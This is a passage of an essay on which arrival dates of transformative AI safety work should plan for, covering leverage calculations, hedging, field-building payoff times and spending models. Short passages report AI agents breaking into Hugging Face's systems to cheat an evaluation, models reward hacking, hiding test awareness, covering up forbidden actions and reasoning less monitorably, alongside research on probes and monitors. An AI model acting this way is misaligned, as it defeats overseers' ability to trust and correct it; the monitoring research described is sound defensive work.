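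Few people can claim to know the difficulty that well, but many are pessimistic about early scenarios, and it's possible to work out how pessimistic they must be to change the answer. Replace the flat distribution with a bell curve over the logarithm of the difficulty. With Ord's probabilities and steady growth, the first model then favours late work only if the chance of success in the early scenario is below about 3%, wherever the curve is centred. Someone who thinks that an early arrival is almost certainly fatal can therefore reasonably work on later ones. A person who gives success a 10% chance can't use the same argument. (Whether early scenarios are that hopeless is part of the 2026 debate on leverage.)

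Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that if some lines of research are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, and researchers can roughly tell which, they will pursue the best first and make only bounded progress after that. This strengthens the case for prioritizing early scenarios, where fewer people will have reached the best ideas.

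A known minimum effort has the opposite effect. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units of effort, so anything less is sure to fail. Research stages that must be done in sequence impose a similar minimum, measured in years instead of researchers. If AI is three years away, a research programme with five one-year stages can't finish in time, however neglected it is.

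## Which arrival dates to plan for, and how to hedge

Cotton-Barratt's models leave out how dangerous a scenario is, and how good the future would be if people got through it. A more general rule takes these in as well:

priority of a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage in it

A scenario's *leverage* is how much good a given effort does if that scenario turns out to be real. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill use the word this way in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

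If the chance of arrival within five years is p, preparing for it deserves priority when that work has more than (1 − p)/p times the leverage of preparing for later arrival. Ord puts p at about 20%, so for him the leverage must be more than 4 times as high. In a reply to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in less than five years, and at 50% any advantage in leverage is enough.

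These probabilities can change quickly. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate for the same milestone by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, so the leverage ratio he would need to prioritise that period fell from nearly 6 to about 2.5. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney says that leverage has received far less attention than probability, and he lists considerations that cover most of the arguments on both sides.

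### Reasons to plan for an early arrival

Besides neglect, Delaney gives predictability as a reason to concentrate on early dates. The predictability argument follows from what Ord called nearsightedness. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, developers will probably have built it from something close to today's language models, and researchers can already test safety methods on those.

Early scenarios may also account for most of the risk. Delaney calls this argument "firefighting", and it applies to people who think the overall risk is low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it comes later. The early scenario then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and the later one 4, so 60% of the total risk comes from a scenario that is only 20% likely.

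It is also easier to switch from an early plan to a late one than the reverse. Someone who prepares for 2028 and sees by 2029 that progress has stalled still has time to make a new plan, while someone who prepared for 2045 and is surprised in 2028 does not. This is a good reason to postpone research that would only help in a late scenario but, as Delaney grants, a poor reason to postpone slow work such as recruitment.

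In his reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. He also expects people to reason better about a near, concrete situation than about a distant one. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree that early-focused work stays useful, since direct work on early scenarios builds up a group of researchers who can later turn to other problems.

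He is less convincing when he expects early plans to do little harm if AI comes late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They may preserve an American lead if AI arrives soon, but by 2035 they would have given China 13 years of strong incentives to build its own chip industry. Ord also worries about people who compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies and governments. If AI arrives in the mid-2030s, the people they pleased may no longer be in charge.

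### Reasons to plan for a later arrival

Later dates leave more time for resources to grow. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and six to 55 times as large in 2045. People would also understand the problem better by then. Researchers have publicly analysed some of the most worrying possibilities, including AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the past few years.

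However, growth doesn't raise leverage by the same amount. Governments and other funders would also have longer to notice the danger, so they might deal with more of it without help. And if the risk is lower to begin with, there is less of it to remove.

Delaney adds that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. If the current US administration is unusually unlikely to accept safety regulation, the prospects for regulation may also be better under a later one.

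Pessimists have a different reason to plan for late dates, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs". Ladish applied this card-game phrase to AI in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. A player who is losing badly in *Magic: The Gathering* should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them were coming, because trying to limit the damage usually just means losing more slowly. If early arrival would almost certainly be fatal, late arrival might be an out.

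This argument and firefighting seem to contradict each other, but both follow from the same assumption. Suppose a piece of work improves the odds of survival by 10%, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. The resulting gain in probability depends on the starting point:

| | Survival if AI is early | Gain from the work | Survival if AI is late | Gain from the work |
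|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 2.0 points | 97% | 0.3 points |
| Pessimist | 2% | 0.2 points | 30% | 2.0 points |

Work makes the most difference in the scenario where the outcome is most in doubt, and people disagree about which scenario that is. The optimist has about seven times as much leverage if AI arrives early, while the pessimist has about ten times as much if it arrives late. Even if the pessimist gave late arrival only a 20% chance, it would deserve about two and a half times the priority of early arrival.

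The table leaves out neglect, which favours the early scenario, so mild pessimism alone doesn't justify planning for late dates. Ladish also warns against planning around "comfortable improbabilities". A late arrival only helps someone who has work in mind that would succeed with more time. Ladish advises anyone without such work to spend the time looking for some.

### Taylor and MacAskill's estimates

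Arguments about leverage usually compare how much people could reduce the risk of an AI takeover in each scenario. Taylor and MacAskill point out that the value of preventing a takeover also depends on what happens afterwards. Let S be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of the future if there is none. If a piece of work raises S by ΔS and V by ΔV, and a takeover counts as zero, the total gain is

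ΔS × V + (S + ΔS) × ΔV.

Taylor and MacAskill call the left-hand term *takeover impact* and the right-hand term *trajectory impact*. Research on controlling AI mainly contributes to takeover impact, while preventing a small group from using obedient AI to seize power contributes to trajectory impact.

They estimated V for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that almost all the expected value lies in a "near-best" future, and that four things must go right to reach one:

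- No group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers, kills everyone or badly damages civilisation.
- Enough of the people with power have values that careful reflection would lead to good conclusions.
- Those people avoid fixing their views too early, falling for corrupting ideas, or failing to strike bargains with people who want something different.

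The two authors gave separate estimates. Each percentage is conditional on there being no takeover and on everything in the rows above it having gone well, so the percentages in a column can be multiplied together.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
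| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's factors for 2027 give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Her factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14. MacAskill's estimates are much lower because he takes seriously the possibility that only a narrow set of starting values is good enough. This doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends on the ratios of the estimates.

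Both authors rate 2035 highest. Taylor's reasoning about concentration of power shows why the middle date could be best. For 2027 she gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive advantage over everyone else, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one, and gives China a 10% chance, with a risk of about 50%. The total risk is

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 24%.

By 2035 the coup risk in a dominant US has fallen to 10%, because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared, but the chance of Chinese dominance has risen to 30%. The total risk is about 20%. By 2045 the chance of Chinese dominance is 50%, which outweighs the further fall in US coup risk.

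From these values it is easy to work out when reducing takeover risk should be aimed at 2027. The extra risk reduction there has to make up for the less valuable future:

ΔS(2027) / ΔS(2035) > V(2035) / V(2027).

The right-hand side is 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point if AI arrived in 2035 should therefore plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it arrived in 2027. By the same method, planning for 2045 instead of 2035 requires a risk reduction 58% to 93% larger. These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is. If arrival around 2035 were twice as likely as arrival around 2027, the thresholds for 2027 would double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

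Taylor and MacAskill warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. They had expected later dates to look better, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes at later dates. They think including V matters more than their numbers for it.

The warning is justified because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows of percentages, which are the hardest to estimate. If the values of those in power and their capacity for reflection were no worse in 2027 than in 2035, the advantage of 2035 would shrink to about 4% in Taylor's estimates and 6% in MacAskill's. A reader who doesn't share their guesses about moral reflection has little reason to give 2027 less weight.

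### Different advice for different people

Taylor and MacAskill think that well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start working to reduce takeover risk now probably meet the threshold and should concentrate on short timelines. Such people are scarce, and if AI arrives early, there will be no time to train many more.

Funders are in a different position, and Taylor and MacAskill advise them to plan for dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives within two years, it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well, because new organisations take time to set up and new staff take time to learn. Arrival around 2035 leaves time to expand. A slower takeoff might also let funders pay for large amounts of safety research by AI that is about as capable as human researchers and still under control.

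They suggest the latest date, around 2045, for people who want to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover. This work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later. If the chance of avoiding one were 60% for an early arrival and 85% for a late one, the same improvement would be worth about 1.4 times as much in the late scenario.

This last recommendation is tentative. Today's AI learns from human text and may be unusually easy to train towards human values. If so, AI that arrives early could be safer than AI that arrives late and is built with other methods. People in AI safety also have close links with the companies now in the lead, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Greenblatt thinks the best objection to his focus on early dates is the argument about improving the future. He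 doubts that improving the future deserves so much work, or that such work has more leverage later, but says he is very uncertain.

The 2027 scenario was almost two years away when Taylor and MacAskill published their estimates in January 2026, and it is now little more than a year away. Their advice to researchers still makes sense if it is about the next few years, but only projects that produce results within months can help with an arrival in 2027.

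### Why a group should spread its effort

To *hedge* is to give a scenario more effort than its probability alone would justify, because being unprepared for it would be very harmful. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, since that is when the world will be least prepared. The rule of probability times leverage supports this even without special caution about risk, because it gives extra weight to scenarios in which a little preparation helps a lot.

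In an interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares the problem to one facing a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the eruption comes later, a town that only planned to evacuate will have wasted years in which it could have built the earthworks. The town has to do both, but different people can work on each.

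Ord proposes the same division of labour for AI. Governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, and individuals should specialise. To see what they gain by specialising, suppose a group consists of five people who work inside AI companies and five students. In a year, each insider can produce 3 units of preparation for an early arrival or 1 for a late one, and each student can produce 1 for an early arrival or 3 for a late one. Others have already produced 5 units for each scenario, and every doubling of the total adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

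| What the group does | Total for early arrival | Total for late arrival | Gain if AI is early | Gain if AI is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prepares for early arrival | 25 | 5 | 23 points | 0 |
| Everyone divides their time equally | 15 | 15 | 16 points | 16 points |
| Insiders prepare for early arrival, students for late | 20 | 20 | 20 points | 20 points |

In either scenario, specialising works better than dividing everyone's time. It also works better than having everyone work on the early scenario, unless the chance of early arrival is above 86%, because switching the students to the early scenario would add only 3 points there and lose 20 in the late one.

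The division of work in the last row is at least as good as any other when the chance of early arrival is between 25% and 75%, so members whose estimates fall in that range don't have to agree about timelines. If an insider thinks early arrival is 70% likely and a student thinks it is 30% likely, they would still agree on what each of them should work on. The same is true if the insider's estimate is 30% and the student's is 70%.

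The group benefits from spreading its work because returns diminish as more people prepare for the same scenario. An individual in a large field hardly affects the totals, so the option with the highest product of probability and leverage for that person remains the best use of nearly all their time. But this reasoning fails if everyone applies it to the same estimates without looking at what others are doing. If thousands of people move to early scenarios because those are neglected, the scenarios will stop being neglected. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* explains that comparing the world with and without one's own action works for someone acting alone, but starts to fail in a community of thousands who adjust to one another.

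Delaney suggests a division similar to the one in the example, with people at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very short timelines and school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours likewise argues that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage.

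Delaney tentatively suggests that someone who wants a single date to plan around use the 30th percentile of their forecast. That was about the beginning of 2029 on the forecast Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026, and it is somewhere between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's. This is a sensible starting point for one person but a poor plan for a whole field, because if everyone followed it, nobody would be preparing for AI to arrive earlier.

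Fear of regret can also distort these choices. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI then makes pointless will feel like a "chump" (the word used in Ord's interview with Wiblin), but the decision may still have been the best one available. A slow project with a large enough payoff can be worth starting even if it has a substantial chance of coming too late.

### Whether present efforts are balanced

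Ord thinks society hedges too little against early arrival. He suspects the AI safety community may have made the opposite mistake by going from hedging against an early date to betting on it, though he admits he can't see everything the community does. In the interview with Wiblin, he called the governments' mistake the bigger one. Wiblin added that even officials who expect powerful AI soon seem to do almost nothing differently. Some of the options they neglect only make sense on particular timelines. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if only two years remained but could be the most important project of all if there were ten.

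Greenblatt replies that most people in AI safety, or at least most of the best ones, should concentrate on early dates. He and Ord agree that there are reasons to focus on early arrival besides its probability. They disagree more about how likely early arrival is and how much of the work would still be useful later. Forecasts have since moved in Greenblatt's direction. If the field put half its effort into preparing for arrival before 2028, that share would roughly match the probability range that Lifland and colleagues give. Under Ord's forecast, it would be a large bet that only a big advantage in leverage could justify.

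Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* questioned whether focusing on early dates is a good hedge, because the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to have solved alignment. A real hedge, on this view, would put more effort into delaying AI. The commenter also complained that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never consider how anyone would solve them if AI came soon, and thought the best answer was to pause AI development. A pause would appeal to a pessimist because it could turn an early scenario into a late one.

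Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its effort between arrival dates, as Delaney suggests doing, so Ord's suspicion is hard to check. One of Delaney's readers proposed a table with a row for each kind of work, such as international agreements or recruitment, a column for each range of arrival dates, and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Comparing those ratings with the number of people doing each kind of work would show where the gaps are. Work that rates highly for every range of dates would be a good choice for anyone who has no idea when AI will arrive.

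## How long field-building and research take to pay off

Transformative AI may arrive before a slow project has had any effect. The simplest way to allow for this is to multiply what the project would achieve by the chance that it pays off in time:

expected value = value if it pays off in time × P(AI arrives after the payoff time)

The *payoff time* is the delay between starting a piece of work and its having an effect.

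### The discount on slow work

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out, and then wait another year or more for it to influence anyone. He sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

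Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 implies a much larger discount. His median was 2030, so a book begun when he held that view would have kept a little less than half its value. The rest of the table is based on the same two forecasts, though they are for slightly different milestones.

| Payoff time | Value left on Ord's forecast | Value left on Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | 90% | 72% |
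| 5 years | 80% | Just under 50% |
| 11 to 12 years | 50% | 24% |

An eleven-year project must be worth three times as much as a three-year project to be the better choice on Kokotajlo's figures, but only 1.8 times as much on Ord's. Projects often differ in value by more than that. Ord guesses that when the option that seemed best before allowing for timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

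The newest forecasts imply a greater loss of value. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. If that range is right, even work that pays off at the end of 2027 loses between a third and two-thirds of its value.

The formula undervalues projects that produce results before they finish. Suppose a five-year project yields a fifth of its value each year, and the risk of AI arriving is the same every year. The project then keeps about 88% of its value instead of 80% on Ord's figures, and about 66% instead of 48% on Kokotajlo's. The discount is also of little use for judging work that people would mainly need if AI came late. Taylor and MacAskill, in Forethought's note on leverage, give the example of building up AI safety research in China. This would probably take a long time, but China is also more likely to lead AI development in the scenarios that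 leave enough time for it.

### From first contact to a working researcher

A newcomer to AI safety usually has to hear about the field, learn the basics, get into a training programme, do some supervised research and find a job. The best-documented part of this path is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. It lasts 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months.

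Waiting to apply and then to start adds to this time. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes for people from outside the usual academic and company routes, and notes that most run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. MATS closed applications for its summer 2026 programme in January and started the programme in June. Someone who waits up to six months for a deadline, then completes the fellowship and its extension, therefore needs between about 14 months and just over two years.

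That is the time for people who are nearly ready. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers after scoring applicants on research, programming and mathematics, among other things. A first-year undergraduate would need several more years to reach that standard, so outreach to students takes about five years to pay off. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think it is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045.

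The outcomes look good, though the evidence comes from MATS itself. It found that 61% of the fellows in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and another 22% were doing some related work. Three-quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code, and about 43% had a conference paper. MATS now says that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety or security. In an earlier call for applications, it gave the same figure only for people who had finished before 2025, who had therefore had time to find a job.

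A 2025 survey of programme alumni suggests that publication takes time. At least 64% of respondents in each earlier cohort had published since the programme, compared with 40% and 33% in the last two cohorts. The samples are small, and successful alumni were more likely to reply, according to the analysis.

The training's contribution to this success is less clear. When asked what MATS had done for them, respondents mentioned better skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three help a capable person get hired sooner. If some of these people would have entered the field anyway, the programme produces results quickly partly because its fellows had done most of the slow learning before they joined.

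Data on the earlier steps are poorer. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, reports that 37% of the 2022 cohort of BlueDot's introductory courses work full-time in AI safety. That would be a remarkably high rate for such courses, and it probably reflects who enrolled as much as what they learned.

Governance training can be equally short. The Washington fellowship described in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) ran from June to August, and each fellow completed a supervised research project.

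Career changes by senior people may be the quickest route. In late 2026 Anthropic (2026) invited professors, company founders and senior engineers to apply for placements of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. It argues that as AI improves, research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, which such people have already learned elsewhere. The company has not yet had time to show results, and it says it wants participants to continue in AI research, which need not mean safety research.

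Anthropic's programme for less senior fellows has produced results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how a fellow improved one of the company's tools for identifying which concepts a model is using partway through its reasoning. Most of the improvement came from discarding noisy data, and other researchers can replace the old version with the new one without changing anything else.

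A five-year doctorate is a better choice than six months of training if it makes the student more than about 1.2 times as productive as the training would on Ord's figures, or about 1.9 times on Kokotajlo's. These thresholds assume a constant yearly risk of arrival and that the student produces nothing useful before finishing the doctorate or the training. Doctoral students do publish useful work, which lowers the threshold, but people who start a job early also keep learning, which raises it. A student with Ord's timelines could easily justify the doctorate, while one with Kokotajlo's would need a special reason, such as a supervisor who already works on the right problem.

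### How fast the field can grow

The field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which implies growth of about 40% a year. The second count may have included organisations that were not in the first, so the average growth in technical staff since 2010, 21% a year, is probably a better guide.

Much of the growth in AI safety research now comes from outside the field's own organisations. A tracker of AI safety papers found nine in 2019, five of them backed by a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026 it found 954, of which only 150 had such backing. Helping these outside researchers choose better problems could pay off sooner than training new researchers.

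The main attraction of field-building is that it compounds. To see when that outweighs the discount, let g be the yearly growth and h the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives. Waiting another year for growth raises the expected number of people available before AI arrives if

(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1.

A 20% chance over five years means h is about 4.4%, so on Ord's forecast any growth above 4.6% a year is enough. On Kokotajlo's, h is about 14% and growth has to exceed 16%. Over eight years, at the two ends of Taylor and MacAskill's 10–25% range, the expected multiple looks like this:

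| Yearly growth | Multiple if AI hasn't arrived | After the discount, Ord | After the discount, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

Field-building is therefore worthwhile even on fairly short timelines if the field keeps growing at the top of its historical range. If growth is at the bottom of that range, field-building is a good investment on Ord's timelines but a poor one on Kokotajlo's.

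Ord's own experience shows how large the multiple can get. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It has grown from two people to more than 10,000 in 17 years, an average of about 65% a year. Ord also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" that Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord had less reason to mention efforts that stalled, so these two examples may overstate typical growth.

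A shortage of mentors is the most obvious limit on growth. MATS had 18 applicants for every place in 2026, but only about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so more outreach would mainly have led to more rejections. If each mentor trains one person a year, and new researchers need three more years before they can mentor anyone, half of all trainees would eventually have to become mentors for the number of mentors to grow by 25% a year. If one in ten did, the number would grow by only 8% a year, which is too slow to justify waiting if Kokotajlo's forecast is right. A programme that turns experienced researchers into mentors may therefore do more for growth than one that attracts beginners.

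People also drift away. Taylor and MacAskill warn that over long periods a movement can lose its values or resources, or fizzle out, and suggest subtracting these risks from the growth rate. Evidence of drift among trained researchers is thin. In its 2024 alumni report, MATS found three people from earlier cohorts who said they were working on AI capabilities. One of them described the work as "alignment and pretraining", so that person may not have left the field.

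Fast growth also means many members are new. In a field growing 25% a year, 36% of members joined within the past two years, about as long as the path through a fellowship can take. If AI arrived while the field was growing this fast, considerably fewer people would be able to help than were in the field.

### Research that pays off within months

Research agendas also differ in how long they take to pay off and in how much of the work is serial (has to be done in order). In the table below, only the 18-month figure comes from a research team's own planning. The longer times are rough judgements.

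| Kind of research | Payoff time | How much is serial |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI models in use | Months | Little, since teams can test many detectors at once |
| Auditing new models and investigating incidents | Months to about 18 months | Little, once the tools exist |
| Basic science of how training shapes behaviour | One to five years | Some, because results suggest the next experiments |
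| Fully explaining how a network works | Perhaps five years or more | Uncertain, and possibly less than researchers thought |
| Foundational theory of agents and their goals | A decade or more | Most of it |

Monitoring can pay off quickly because researchers can try it on existing models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies models that cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear signal inside the models that accompanies the cheating, and trained *probes*, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to pick it up in real time. The paper came out in September and opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on an evaluation.

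Auditing tools can pay off nearly as quickly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it runs, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have contained much of the activation's information.

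Before publishing the method in May, the researchers had already used it in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The audit revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

### Anthropic's change of plan

Anthropic's interpretability group, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is the clearest example of a team moving towards research that is useful sooner. For years its main goal was to understand networks completely, by breaking them into meaningful parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the group has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

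Methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent because the easiest form of monitoring, reading what a model writes while it reasons, may be getting less effective. Developers can currently learn a lot this way. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

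AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and interpretability is well suited to finding out. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic has built monitors that use it. Lindsey doesn't think these tools are reliable enough yet to be the main line of defence.

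None of these reasons requires a particular forecast. Anthropic's researchers found that fast work had become more useful, which would be true even if transformative AI were 20 years away. So the change is weaker evidence about timelines than it might seem, and people with long timelines can agree with it. The group also still works on slower questions, through basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

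Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. It moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter directly for making AGI go well, with experiments to measure progress (Smith 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Fast changes like these complicate training. Garg points out in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* that fellowship projects are in effect bets on what the next researchers should know. Anthropic's group changed its priorities in less time than many people need to get from an application to a job. It is safer to teach skills that carry over between agendas, such as designing good experiments, than the details of any one agenda.

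### Whether to keep slow research alive

The best argument for slow research is that methods developed quickly may not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. To prevent a takeover, a method has to still work when transformative AI arrives.

Allowing for this can reverse the ranking. Suppose a monitoring method is ready in one year and stops working after five, while a theory takes eleven or twelve years but then lasts. Under Ord's forecast, there is about a 16% chance that AI arrives while the monitoring method works and a 50% chance that it arrives after the theory is ready. Under Kokotajlo's, the figures are about 40% and 24%.

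The comparison makes the theory look better than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that the theory succeeds. If the chance of success is one in five, the theory's 50% falls to 10% and its 24% to about 5%. Second, it assumes that nobody replaces the monitor, although its builders will probably be working on a successor. So the argument depends on whether quick methods will eventually fail in a way that no further quick method can fix. If advanced AI could hide its intentions from every detector that people know how to build, only a deeper understanding would help, and researchers would need to have started on it years earlier.

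Serial work also loses more from delay, since more money later can't make up for the lost years. (AI that speeds up research could change this, but experiments and theory may not speed up equally.)

Payoff times are hard to predict, which is another reason not to drop slow agendas completely. In the early years of interpretability, researchers found individual neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, and that understanding a network first required training a second model to untangle it.

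Cammarata helped produce that evidence, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and others misread it. In the image network that had seemed most tangled, ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of a modern language model, about 90% of the responses examined had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

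Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron does is also far from knowing what the whole network will do. But if the hypothesis is roughly right, a complete explanation of a network may be years closer than it seemed when Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned away from that goal.

The same history supports the main objection to slow research, that researchers may be unable to tell whether they are making progress. Cammarata says the famous example of a concept hidden among unrelated neurons was the only one he ever saw, yet it helped set the direction of the field for years. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should test their ideas on tasks that stand in for real safety goals. His example is work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested,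 where directly adjusting the model's activations worked better than more complicated methods. A team that only pursued a complete explanation might never have compared these methods.

Foundational theory is the hardest case, because it offers few such tests and takes the longest to pay off. It is also a small field. Of the 620 or so technical staff counted in 2025, only about 12 worked at organisations devoted to it, although academics elsewhere also contribute. If current staff numbers are a fair guide to total effort, moving 12 more people into theory would double the effort there and cut everything else by 2%. Assuming logarithmic returns, the move would be worthwhile unless doubling all the other work were worth at least 35 times or so as much as doubling theory. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the discount accounts for a factor of only about four, so a low chance of success would have to account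 for the remaining factor of about nine.

This calculation supports having a few dozen theorists rather than hundreds, and it depends on finding people suited to the work. Someone who could be building monitors at a leading company would give up far more by switching to theory than a mathematician with no interest in language models would.

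## When to spend money, influence and credibility

Unlike labour, money can be saved, and a funder who invests it now can have more to spend when AI is closer. Spending early gives research and organisations time to develop. It should be clearer what to buy during *crunch time*, the last months or few years before transformative AI, but by then money may no longer buy anything useful.

### A model of how fast to spend

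Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money meant for making AGI go well. The funder can save it, or spend it on research or on *influence*, meaning a say in how developers build AI, whether through personal connections or through law. Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) then change as follows, with the model's best-guess numbers filled in:

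dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. The return on savings, r, starts at 20% a year and falls to 8.5%. c(t) is how much influence a given sum buys, which shrinks as other groups compete for the same developers and officials.

The small exponents mean that returns diminish steeply within any one year. Suppose one funder spends 1 unit of money on research every year for ten years and gets 10 units of research (ignoring depreciation). Another invests the same 10 units of money until they have grown to 100, then spends everything in the final year. That buys 100^0.3, or about 4, units of research. If the exponent were 0.5, the two funders would do equally well.

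Research and influence together make up *preparedness*, S. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and k sets how steep the curve is. The best schedule maximises the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year, mainly to account for the risk of other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer searched for this schedule by computer using optimal control, a mathematical method for choosing a whole sequence of decisions at once. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

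| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5% |

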